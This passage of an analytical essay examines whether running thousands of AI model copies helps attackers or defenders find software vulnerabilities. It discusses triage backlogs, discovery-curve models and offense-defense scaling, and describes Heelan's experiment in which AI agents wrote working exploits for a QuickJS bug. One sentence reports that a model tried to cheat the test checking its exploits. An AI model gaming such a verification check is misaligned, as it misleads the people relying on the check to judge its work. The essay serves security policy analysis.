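The creative AI overtakes the faster one in weekly finds after about 11 months and in total finds after a little over three years. The paper therefore recommends creativity for someone who wants to find as many vulnerabilities as possible over many years, but speed for a developer who wants to clear a product of vulnerabilities before release. For the developer, a creative searcher that never stops finding new vulnerabilities could even be harmful.

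The faster AI multiplies every bug's detection probability p by the same factor, just as more machines would. The creative AI raises p most for the rarest bugs. An α of 0.04 is an extreme assumption, though, because total finds would then grow almost in proportion to time for ten years. The value is illustrative and does not come from measurements.

The fuzzer's row is probably based on a mistake. The paper gives α values of 2 to 4 for blackbox fuzzing, but these appear to be the exponents that CERT's experimenters fitted to their data, which describe how detection probability falls with a bug's rank, not how the discovery rate falls over time. Converting them with α = 1 − 1/exponent gives 0.55 for ffmpeg and 0.72 for jpegtran. Both are below one, so the fuzzer would keep finding bugs, but at a falling rate. With α at 0.55 and C refitted to the paper's estimate of 36 bugs in 18 days, after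 a year it would still be finding about one new bug a week, roughly as many as the humans.

The comparison between the two AIs does not depend on that row. The human α of 0.4 supports the case for variety because it describes a crowd, in which newcomers can bring methods that earlier participants did not use. A succession of AI models could produce a similarly slow decline if each release made its own first pass, even if copies of any one model soon found little new.

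## Checking findings and turning them into exploits

Reports from fuzzers and AI agents need checking before anyone can fix or exploit a vulnerability. Several reports may describe the same bug, and a reported bug may not exist or may not endanger anyone. Security teams call this checking triage. After triage, a defender still has to write a fix, and an attacker has to write an exploit, which uses the vulnerability to do something the software should prevent.

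| Step | What its cost grows with | Can it run in parallel? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Raw reports | Yes, but every report needs comparing with all known bugs |
| Reproducing the bug | Distinct claims, true or false | Yes, by machine if the report includes a test case |
| Judging severity | Distinct bugs that reproduce | Only among people who know the code |
| Fixing | Distinct bugs | Only among people who know the code |
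| Writing an exploit | Bugs the attacker chooses to pursue | Yes, increasingly by machine |

### How many reports survive

On V8, about one in ten raw reports from each system was an actionable vulnerability (45 of 441 for BigSleep and 37 of 316 for Fuzzilli). Among the reports classed as vulnerabilities, about half of BigSleep's were actionable, compared with a fifth of Fuzzilli's. One likely reason is that many Fuzzilli instances keep hitting the same bug until someone fixes it, while BigSleep reviews each change once.

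ClusterFuzz, which files the reports for both systems, recognises duplicates by a signature derived from the stack trace, the list of functions active when the program crashed. Groß explains that one bug can cause crashes through slightly different code paths, and ClusterFuzz then files it twice. Two bugs can also crash in the same place and be filed as one.

Echo cut its three models' 446 findings to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and code that an attacker cannot reach. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the models rated 45% of the 121 issues High or Critical, but only 26% of the 121 were still rated that severe after validation. That leaves 31 serious issues, or about one for every 14 findings. The models' ratings of individual issues differed widely. For example, GLM-5.3 rated one issue Critical,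 Mythos rated it High and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Echo rated it Low after testing.

### Why repetition makes the ratio worse

If each run reports bug i with probability p_i, then n runs produce n × Σ p_i reports of real bugs on average. This total grows linearly with n, while the number of distinct bugs levels off. In the ten scans of Pillow, a typical run reported 134 places, and the tenth run added 5.5 new ones and about 128 repeats. A thousand runs would produce 134,000 reports for between 300 and 460 distinct places.

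Software can remove many of those repeats cheaply, because they point to the same lines of code. It can't remove a false alarm that only one run has raised, since that looks like a new discovery. Suppose the first run finds 20 real bugs, each doubling of runs adds ten more, and every run also raises two false alarms that no other run has raised:

| Runs | Distinct real bugs | Distinct false alarms | Share that is real |
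|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| 16 | 60 | 32 | 65% |
| 256 | 100 | 512 | 16% |
| 4,096 | 140 | 8,192 | 1.7% |

The numbers are invented, and false alarms would eventually run out because a program has only so many places that look suspicious. But half of the unlisted findings in the Snyk scans appeared in only one scan out of five, which suggests that one-off reports are common. In the example, an automatic check that rejected 99% of the false alarms would leave 82 after 4,096 runs, and 63% of the remaining findings would be real. How many runs are worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whether the checking can be automated.

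When several people search the same code, nobody can remove the duplicates before they reach the maintainers. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau (posting as wtarreau, 2026) says the Linux kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day. Most are now correct, but every day different people send in the same bug, which he says had never happened before. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained in May 2026 of "enormous duplication" by people running the same tools.

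Even a single organisation can miss duplicates among its own findings. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered its count of vulnerabilities reported to maintainers, chiefly because many were duplicates of its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Those duplicates had passed Anthropic's own checks and taken up maintainers' time.

### What a machine can check

A machine can easily verify a crash by rerunning the test case with a sanitizer enabled and checking whether the same fault occurs. Thousands of these checks can run at once. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, tested Mythos Preview on its own code. It deliberately sets its bug-finding software to over-report, and it found that a working proof of concept greatly shortens the time needed to assess a finding. Without one, people and models must spend effort dismissing each speculative report.

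A logic flaw may leave nothing for a machine to detect, so somebody has to know that the program should have behaved differently. Anthropic's test on known logic bugs avoided this problem by comparing patched and unpatched versions, but an undiscovered bug has no patched version. If the project has written its rules down precisely, a machine can check the program against them. Otherwise, a person usually has to decide whether the behavior is wrong.

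A reproduced bug may also be harmless. The best-documented case is curl, which has billions of installations. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a free service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with test cases. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts of the maintainers, whom he leads:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity Low | 5 |
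| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Wrong, and the proposed fix would have created the flaw | 1 |

Of the findings, 91% pointed to a real problem and 11% to a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the 11% figure. Still, the gap explains how security firms can confirm 94.2% of the findings they review, as Anthropic reports, while maintainers remain unimpressed. Anthropic's rate also counts bugs somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

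Models tend to rate severity too high. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings in Anthropic's public register that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, and the findings with both ratings may not be typical, but Echo's result points the same way. Severity is hard to judge partly because it depends on how people use the software. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, describes AI-found bugs that need a sequence of options no real application is likely to use. He notes elsewhere that people who report bugs also misjudge severity.

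### Heelan's exploit experiment

An attacker's last step is to write an exploit, and a machine can often check without human help whether it works. In January 2026 Heelan tested how well AI agents could write exploits for one previously unknown vulnerability in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He built agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and gave them six scenarios with different protections and goals. Together the agents wrote more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

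Heelan gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 per run with Opus 4.5. The agents solved most scenarios in under an hour. GPT-5.2's successful run on the hardest one took just over three hours and cost about $50, or around $150 including the other parallel runs. A program tested whether each exploit worked by checking that it had done something the interpreter could not normally do. Such a test has to be hard to fool, and heise online's *AI and Security* reports that Heelan caught one of the models trying to cheat.

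From this he concludes that a group's ability to develop exploits and break into networks will soon depend on its token throughput over time rather than on how many hackers it employs. Writing exploits meets his two conditions for a task to scale this way: an agent can search for solutions without human help, and it has a fast and accurate way to verify them.

The experiment supports the claim for exploit writing on a modest target. QuickJS has at most a tenth of the code of the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and Heelan says that only a real attempt on those would settle whether agents can exploit them. The agents also relied on known gaps in the protections and did not find a general new way to break them. All 40 exploits use the same vulnerability, and an attacker needs only one exploit that works against a given set of protections, so most of the others add little. Spending more tokens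 at this step turns a known bug into a working exploit more reliably, but it does not find new bugs.

### Where defenders run out of people

Anthropic's figures for open-source software are the most detailed record of what happens after discovery. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), and the November ones from the public dashboard of Anthropic (2026):

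| Findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those five months the models produced about 15,000 more candidates, the firms reviewed about 4,500, and maintainers patched about 530. The number of candidates that no outside firm had reviewed grew from about 21,000 to 32,000, although Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without that review. Anthropic calls human triage "the rate limiting step".

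The low number of patches exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some fixes appear without announcement and many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several maintainers asked for slower disclosure because they needed more time to write patches. Delay also wastes work, since other people find the same bugs in the meantime. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

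OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme also needs people to check findings. According to Tech Trenches' *AI Finds the Holes*, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits searched 19 open-source projects in the programme's first week and submitted 64 proposed code changes. Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding before a maintainer saw it.

For a while in October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day. In a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that assessing a single report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Once the team has confirmed a problem, fixing it is usually quick. He also quotes an example from Contrast Security, a vendor, in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding, compared with nine cents to produce each one. The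 example assumes that a person reads every finding.

Paying outsiders for bugs has become harder to sustain. curl ended its bounty in February 2026 because of worthless AI reports. The worthless reports then largely stopped, but Stenberg (2026) found in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them were confirmed as vulnerabilities. The more accurate reports made more work for the team, because a plausible report takes longer to dismiss. In *Vulnerability Finding*, Shostack cites an April Dark Reading report that HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, had paused some of its own over an AI-led "remediation crisis". In October curl decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people could help, even though this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the bugs.

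Some defenders keep up. Anthropic says companies using its Claude Security product patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code instead of going through volunteers. Mozilla, which has paid staff and its own test systems, shipped 423 security fixes in a month. The shortage is therefore worst where a few maintainers look after widely used software. AI-written patches could ease it, but at curl only some of the patches in Anthropic's reports were nearly right, and most fixes still took human work.

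### What an attacker can skip

An attacker has far less to review. Shostack argues that attackers can tolerate a low hit rate because building the exploit is already part of their job, and a false alarm won't produce one. They also don't need to agree on a severity rating, write a fix or answer other people's duplicate reports.

Attackers still spend tokens on false alarms. Suppose an attacker gives every candidate ten exploit-writing runs at Heelan's price of $30 per run. In the invented example above, going from 128 runs to 256 adds ten real bugs and 256 false alarms. Trying all 266 candidates would cost about $80,000, or $8,000 per real bug, and take hardly any human time. The price could be much higher on harder targets, but the attacker can stop after the first success.

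Defenders can use the same filter to decide which bugs to fix first, but they can't safely ignore all the bugs that fail it, because a better model or a more patient attacker might exploit a bug that one agent could not. An attacker, by contrast, can drop a promising bug at no risk and try the next one.

An attacker who needs little may still find nothing useful. None of the 45 findings at curl was worse than Low severity, so an attacker with the same list would have had little to work with. Exploits are also only part of an intrusion. Heelan points out that moving through a victim's network and stealing data require decisions inside a live system, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. An agent can't try these steps thousands of times in private and keep the attempt that worked, so he considers his experiment much weaker evidence about those steps.

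## What thousands of AI copies are worth to attackers and defenders

An attacker who can write exploits easily still needs a bug that the defender has missed. The number of such bugs that another thousand copies of a model would find depends on how much the defender has already searched. The discovery curve S(n), the expected number of distinct bugs found with effort n, gives an estimate of this number.

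### A defender who searches first

Suppose a defender searches a program with effort n and fixes every bug found. An attacker then searches the fixed program independently, in the same way, with r times the effort. The defender misses a bug of detection probability p with probability (1 − p)^n, and the attacker's search finds such a bug with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(rn). The chance of both is

(1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^((1 + r)n)

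Adding this up over all the bugs gives

attacker's expected new bugs = S((1 + r)n) − S(n)

So the attacker finds as many new bugs, on average, as the defender would have found by searching for longer with the attacker's machines. If each doubling of effort finds b bugs, the difference is b × log₂(1 + r). The table also applies the formula to the earlier example in which a search has found 100 bugs and the next doubling will find 41, on either a logarithmic or a square-root curve:

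| Attacker's effort relative to the defender's (r) | Logarithmic growth | Logarithmic, b = 41 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14b | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | b | 41 | 41 |
| 10 | 3.5b | 142 | 232 |
| 100 | 6.7b | 273 | 905 |

On the logarithmic curve, an attacker with 100 times the defender's effort finds less than seven times as many new bugs as one who matches the defender. For a much weaker attacker, though, the expected number of new bugs grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. Going from 1% to 10% of the defender's effort raises it from 0.014b to 0.14b.

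### The Google example

Böhme and Falk open their paper with an imaginary contest between Google and an attacker. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines. It then runs the same fuzzers for a month on 2.5 million machines, 100 times as many, and finds and fixes five critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker with twice as many machines as Google's 2.5 million would have at most about a 15% chance of finding an unknown critical bug in a month, and that one with 100 times as many as Google's 2.5 million would find five or fewer.

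A hundredfold increase is 6.64 doublings, so b is 5 / 6.64, or about 0.75. The formula then gives:

- 100 times Google's machines: 0.75 × log₂(101) ≈ 5.0 bugs
- twice Google's machines: 0.75 × log₂(3) ≈ 1.2 bugs

The first result agrees with their estimate, but the second does not. Even if the attacker gets only one doubling beyond Google's search, the expected number of bugs is 0.75. If the searches find each bug independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one is at least 53% when the expected number is 0.75, and about 70% when it is 1.2.

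Böhme and Falk don't show how they got 15%, but it equals log 2 / log 100, the share of the five bugs that one doubling accounts for. They may have forgotten to multiply by five. Their law is an upper limit, so the true chance could still be as low as 15%, but the law doesn't imply that figure.

The value of b also depends on how long Google had been searching. If it had already run the 25,000 machines for two years, the big month would have doubled its total effort only about 2.4 times. That would make b 2.1, and the attacker with twice the machines would expect about three bugs.

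### When both sides get more copies

When a company sells the same model to everyone, attackers and defenders may both scale up. If their efforts are equal, the formula becomes S(2n) − S(n), which is the number of bugs the next doubling would find. More compute for both sides therefore helps the attacker where finds per doubling are rising and the defender where they are falling. On a logarithmic curve, the extra compute makes no difference. On the square-root curve, the attacker finds twice as many new bugs each time both sides quadruple their effort.

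Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this question with a simpler model. A system has N vulnerabilities, and each side finds a number proportional to its effort until none are left. The two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, and nobody adds new vulnerabilities. If the attacker's effort is enough to find A vulnerabilities and the defender's is enough to find D, the attacker expects to hold

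A × (N − D) / N

that the defender doesn't know about. With ten vulnerabilities and equal efforts, the results are:

| Vulnerabilities each side finds | Unknown to the defender |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both invest more in searching for vulnerabilities, attackers benefit at first, because two small searches rarely find the same ones. Further investment helps defenders, who eventually find nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive", and also find it in a model of ground invasions, where defenders leave gaps in their line until their army is large enough to hold the whole front.

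A single bug follows the same pattern in the discovery model. If x is the defender's chance of missing the bug, the probability that an equally equipped attacker finds it and the defender doesn't is x − x², which peaks at 25% when x is one half. For a whole program, the turning point depends on how the bugs vary in difficulty. In Böhme and Falk's simulation of 1,000 bugs, each doubling of the number of machines, from 16 into the billions, adds about 31 bugs, so the defender's advantage begins only beyond that range. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that diminishing returns don't remove the eventual turn towards defence. Diminishing returns can, however, push that turn beyond any realistic budget.

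Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated bug-finding ambiguous. Better tools increase both sides' capacity to find bugs, which may help attackers at first. But attackers and defenders may find the same bugs more often with automated tools than with human searchers, and this overlap favours defenders. In the long run, they expect defenders to win if their tools can find a large majority of vulnerabilities faster than developers add new ones.

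All of this assumes that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that if the defender spends nothing, any spending by the attacker gives the attacker an advantage. Many organisations are closer to spending nothing than to spending what Google does.

### Do vulnerabilities run out?

A defender's search helps only if it leaves noticeably fewer bugs for others to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether it does. He looked for a decline in the discovery rate as software aged, using 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database. He found no significant decline in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they were introduced, he found a clear decline for only one year out of four. Even under the assumptions most favourable to depletion, half of the vulnerabilities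 remained undiscovered after about 2.5 years.

If the number of bugs found grows in proportion to effort, S((1 + r)n) − S(n) equals r × S(n). An attacker with 100 times the defender's effort would find 100 times as many bugs as the defender did, and each extra copy would be worth as much as the first. The claim that extra copies add little therefore depends on searching depleting the supply of undiscovered bugs.

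But Rescorla's data cannot distinguish between a supply of bugs that isn't running out and a growing effort to find them. If the number of bugs found grows with the logarithm of the total effort spent on a program, and that total doubles every year, people will also find the same number of bugs each year. Rescorla acknowledged that he had no independent measure of effort.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment criticised the database for unreliable dates and missing vulnerabilities. He dated the vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD 2.2 operating system more carefully. Two statistical models fitted his data acceptably and both indicated depletion, though he noted that other models might fit without showing depletion. His larger 2006 study with Schechter found that depletion began later and went more slowly than he had first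 estimated, but the rate of vulnerability reports in the old code still fell. Neither study solved the problem of measuring effort.

In *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, Spring (2023) argues from the theory of computing that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is practically unlimited. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including many questions about security. Spring infers that vulnerabilities are "dense", meaning that there is always another one to find, and recommends fast patching and resilient systems over trying to find them all. He contrasts this with the view of the security expert Dan Geer, who thought vulnerabilities were scarce enough for someone to buy the world's supply.

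The theory is good reason not to expect a complete list of vulnerabilities for an arbitrary program, but it does not determine how many the next doubling of effort will find. A program could contain unlimited vulnerabilities and still yield only one per doubling, or it could contain a few hundred that are all easy to find. Spring's advice makes sense in the first case, because more searching would remove the remaining vulnerabilities very slowly.

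WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a talk at the Black Hat security conference by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University. His team found about 300 flaws in the Linux kernel with older GPT models, compared with 479 reported for Claude Mythos. The count rose to about 600 when the team added workflows like those used with Mythos, and to about 1,000 when they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities. Tony Anscombe, who wrote the article, hopes that discovery will peak once AI has worked through existing software, and that developers will catch most new flaws before release.

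Those figures show no sign of levelling off. The method changed with each increase, so they also don't show how much more runs of one method would have added. If the final total includes the first 300, a defender who had fixed those would still have left about 700 for someone with the better set-up to find.

Worldwide counts of bugs found have the same weakness as Rescorla's data. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a claim that 3% of all the critical bugs ever found were found in a single month. Even if that is accurate, it could reflect a huge remaining supply of bugs or a huge increase in searching. One reader commented on the post that the surge is good news, because the bugs were already there and people are now fixing them.

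### How often two searches find the same bug

Rediscovery is easier to measure than the number of bugs left, and it reveals how quickly returns fall. If two independent searches use the same effort, each finds S(n) bugs, and together they find S(2n). The share of one search's finds that the other also finds is therefore

2 − S(2n) / S(n)

| Search | Share that an equal second search also finds |
|---|---|
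| No depletion | 0% |
| Square-root curve | 59% |
| One scan of Pillow | 76% |
| Five scans of Pillow | 83% |
| Böhme and Falk's simulation, 1,024 machines | 91% |

The Pillow figures describe places that gpt-5-mini reported, many of which may be false alarms. Overlap between different tools can be much lower.

The last row also shows that two searches can keep finding the same vulnerabilities even when most remain undiscovered. In the simulation, 1,024 machines find 339 of the 1,000 bugs, yet the chance of rediscovery is 91%, because both searches find mostly the easy ones. Rescorla's reasoning is flawed because he assumed that every remaining vulnerability is equally likely to be found next. Under that assumption, the chance of rediscovery cannot exceed the share of all vulnerabilities that people ever find, which would be 34% here.

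Estimates of how often different people find the same vulnerability in real software vary. Rescorla's half-life of 2.5 years implies that others would rediscover at most about a quarter of vulnerabilities within a year. On a mailing list in June 2004, Rescorla conceded that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study. Ozment used Microsoft's patch announcements to show that different people often found the same vulnerability within a fairly short time. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart, of the research organisation RAND, the most sophisticated analysis then available. They also considered it inconclusive, but its results supported Rescorla's view that rediscovery is rare.

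All these studies predate the use of AI agents. The Linux kernel's security team now receives duplicate bug reports from different people every day, which suggests that rediscovery has become more common, at least among people using similar tools. Nobody has published a rediscovery rate for attackers, who rarely announce what they find.

Rediscovery also determines whether publishing a fix does more good than harm. A patch tells attackers about a bug, and many users install it late. Rescorla calculates that publishing reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

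chance of rediscovery × (cost of secret attacks + cost of public attacks) > cost of public attacks

If secret attacks would do as much damage as the ones that follow publication, publishing is better only when the chance of rediscovery exceeds 50%. It is clearly better at 91%, but at a few percent, keeping the bug secret would do less damage by this calculation. If AI makes rediscovery common, it strengthens the case for fixing bugs quickly, because a secret bug is unlikely to stay secret.

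### The strongest case that copies add little

The argument is most convincing for a single, well-maintained product, such as a browser that updates itself. Before each release, its developer runs the best available model on the code with a large budget and fixes what it finds. An attacker can only rent the same model, usually with less compute. The expected number of new bugs is then below b, and the developer has already fixed most of what the attacker's copies would have found.

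The value of b may be very small for serious bugs. The 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl included only five vulnerabilities, all of Low severity. If only one in a hundred bugs is worth exploiting, an attacker needs 100 times as many finds to get one as if every bug were. On a logarithmic curve, that takes 100 times as many doublings, which would require an impractical number of copies.

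Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, makes the closest published argument, although it concerns break-ins rather than the search for bugs. Suppose a system has n defences, and each fails against a given attack with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through all of them is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

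With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. Each additional defence allows about 2.3 times as many attacks at the same risk, so withstanding five million attacks takes about 17 more defences. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number or quality of defences can offset exponential increases in attacks.

A company may struggle to find seventeen more defences that fail independently, even though the increase is small. The conclusion also changes if attackers learn. In Lohn's second model, an attacker who has beaten a defence once can beat it every time, so the defences fall one after another. The average number of failed attempts before the attacker beats all n defences is then n(1 − p)/p. For 27 defences that each fail 43% of the time, that is about 36, compared with roughly eight billion attempts if the attacker doesn't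 learn.

Defenders then have to catch the attacker during those attempts. Lohn gives an example with 100,000 attackers and 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. If the defender detects 5% of attempts and repairs everything after each detection, the chance of a breach is just under 5%. Doubling any one of the detection rate, the number of defences or the attempts needed per defence cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

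That result assumes that attackers don't share what they learn. Lohn considers this realistic because sharing might alert the defender. But one attacker who runs 100,000 copies of a model has no such reason to stop them from sharing. The search for bugs also happens mostly on the attacker's own computers, where the defender can't detect it.

### One bug can be enough

Even on a hardened target, a small number of expected bugs can mean a high chance of finding one. If the formula gives an expected number E, the chance of finding at least one bug is at least 1 − e^(−E), provided that the finds are independent:

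| Bugs per doubling (b) | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% | 29% | 49% |
| 1 | 13% | 63% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When b is 10, an attacker with a tenth of the defender's effort will probably find something, so extra copies add little to the chance of success. When b is 0.1, extra copies matter a great deal, since 100 times the effort raises the chance from 10% to 49%.

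Diminishing returns also make it hard for the defender to close the gap. With b = 1, the defender needs about 14 times the attacker's effort to reduce the expected number of bugs that the defender misses and the attacker finds to 0.1, and 144 times to reduce it to 0.01. Rescorla cites Anderson's theoretical argument that a large number of hard-to-find vulnerabilities favours the attacker, who needs only one of them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* extends the point to whole systems, where a defender has to consider every path to the attacker's goal and the attacker needs only one complete path.

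The value of one bug depends on the target. Attacking a browser, for example, often takes several bugs in a row because of its sandbox. If each of two necessary steps has a 63% chance of having a usable bug, the chance that both do is about 40%.

### Bugs that stay open

The formula assumes that the defender fixes everything immediately. If developers fix only a share f of what they find, an equally equipped attacker can also use some of the rest. The expected number becomes

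b + (1 − f) × (S(n) − b)

Suppose the defender has found 100 bugs and b is 10. The attacker expects to find 10 bugs if developers fix all 100, but 55 if they fix only half, most of them already known to the defender. Anthropic knows of patches for only about an eighth of the findings it has reported to open-source maintainers. Some of the others may be harmless or already fixed, but a backlog of that size can matter more than the shape of the discovery curve.

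Shostack + Friends Blog notes that every code change, including a fix, has some chance of creating a problem, and that finding vulnerabilities is accelerating much faster than fixing them.

### Targets that nobody has searched

An attacker who doesn't care which system to break into can avoid hardened products and point its copies at programs that no defender has searched, where the easiest bugs to find are still there. In Böhme and Falk's simulation, the first machine finds 45 bugs in an untouched program, while another 1,024 machines find only 31 in a program that a defender has already searched with 1,024.

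The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* argues that AI will do the most damage to targets that skilled attackers used to ignore, such as routers, printers and hospital systems. These attackers had limited time, so they concentrated on valuable targets such as browsers. AI agents remove that limit, so attackers can "just aim at everything". The author worries less about Chrome, iOS and Android, which have expert staff and update themselves, than about equipment that somebody has to update in person.

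The essay's claim is a forecast, not a measurement. One colleague quoted in the essay expects layered defences to keep exploits difficult even when vulnerabilities are easy to find. But the forecast doesn't require agents to find anything very difficult. When thousands of copies are spread across thousands of different targets, their total findings grow almost in proportion to the number of copies, just as fuzzing many programs finds more bugs than fuzzing a few for longer with the same total machine time.

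### A better model on one side

If the attacker's model finds every bug ten times as easily as the defender's, that is equivalent to having ten times as many copies, so the advantage adds at most 3.3b bugs on a logarithmic curve. The danger is greater if the attacker's model finds bugs that the defender's cannot find at all. Suppose there are 50 such bugs, and the attacker's model has a 10% chance of finding each of them per run. The defender's model will miss all 50 however many times it runs, while ten runs of the attacker's model will find about 33.

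The Arizona State results suggest that a better workflow could produce such a gap without a new model. The gap can also favour the defender. If a developer gives software maintainers early access to a new model, the maintainers can fix many of the bugs it finds before attackers can use it. This helps less if attackers get a comparable model before the fixes are finished.

### Races after a release or a patch

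If the developer doesn't search a new version before release, the defender loses its head start on bugs in the new code. When both sides start at the same time, the attacker finds a given bug first with probability r / (1 + r), where r is the ratio of the attacker's copies to the defender's. An attacker with 100 times as many copies finds about 99% of the bugs first. That lead lasts until the defender finds and fixes the same bugs.

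After a patch, the attacker knows roughly where the bug is and has until users install the fix to exploit it. Rescorla notes that many machines stay vulnerable for months. Suppose each one-hour run has a 0.1% chance of turning the patch into a working exploit. One copy running for a week then has about a 15% chance of success, while a thousand copies reach 95% in three hours.

Even if the returns from adding AI copies diminish early, that doesn't protect against an attacker who wants one known bug quickly. Copies also help defenders, who can use them to search every change before release and test patches faster, but they can't make hospitals install the patches.

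### What a safety argument would need

No published safety case seems to rely on the claim that a model is harmless in attackers' hands because running more copies of it adds little. Böhme and Falk provide the curve of diminishing returns, Garfinkel and Dafoe analyze the contest between attackers and defenders, and Lohn makes the comparison with independent attacks, but none of them concludes that any AI model is safe.

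The claim needs several premises:

| Premise | Support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A defender has already searched the target with an equally good model | Large-scale AI searches of Chrome and Firefox | Many devices and smaller projects have had no such search |
| Each further doubling finds few serious bugs | The fuzzing studies and curl's low-severity findings | No counts of confirmed bugs over thousands of AI runs |
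| Defenders fix the bugs, and users install the fixes in time | Browsers that update themselves | Maintainers' backlogs and slow patching elsewhere |
| Attackers have no better model or method | Everyone can rent the same public models | Changes of workflow and training more than tripled the count at Arizona State |
| A single bug is not enough | Sandboxes and Lohn's layered defences | Attackers who learn can beat defences one by one |
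| The copies work independently | Separate runs fit the formula | Nobody has measured how much shared notes help at equal cost |

Most of the premises are plausible for a fully patched browser when the attacker has the same model as the defender but less compute. The first and third fail for hospital equipment that nobody has updated in years, and the others hardly matter there.

Critics of the claim emphasise the number of attacks rather than the number of distinct bugs. *Offense at Scale*, by the AI security company Irregular, argues that as models lower the cost of each successful break-in, attackers will try more often. Defenders then have to review every alert and investigate every incident, so even copies that find no new vulnerability would add to their work. But Aspen Digital, which has tried to measure the balance between attackers and defenders across the whole internet, suggests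 that defenders may be gaining ground, particularly in software security. Its measure covers far more than AI, so it can't confirm any of the premises above.

Even if every premise held, the claim would apply only to the extra copies. The first few runs of a new model find the most bugs, and an attacker may not need any more runs. Diminishing returns are therefore more relevant to limits on compute than to the decision to release a model. Cutting an attacker's effort from 100 times the defender's to ten times reduces the expected finds by only about half, from 6.7b to 3.5b. Withholding the model from the attacker until defenders have searched with it and installed the fixes also removes the bugs that the attacker's first runs would have found.
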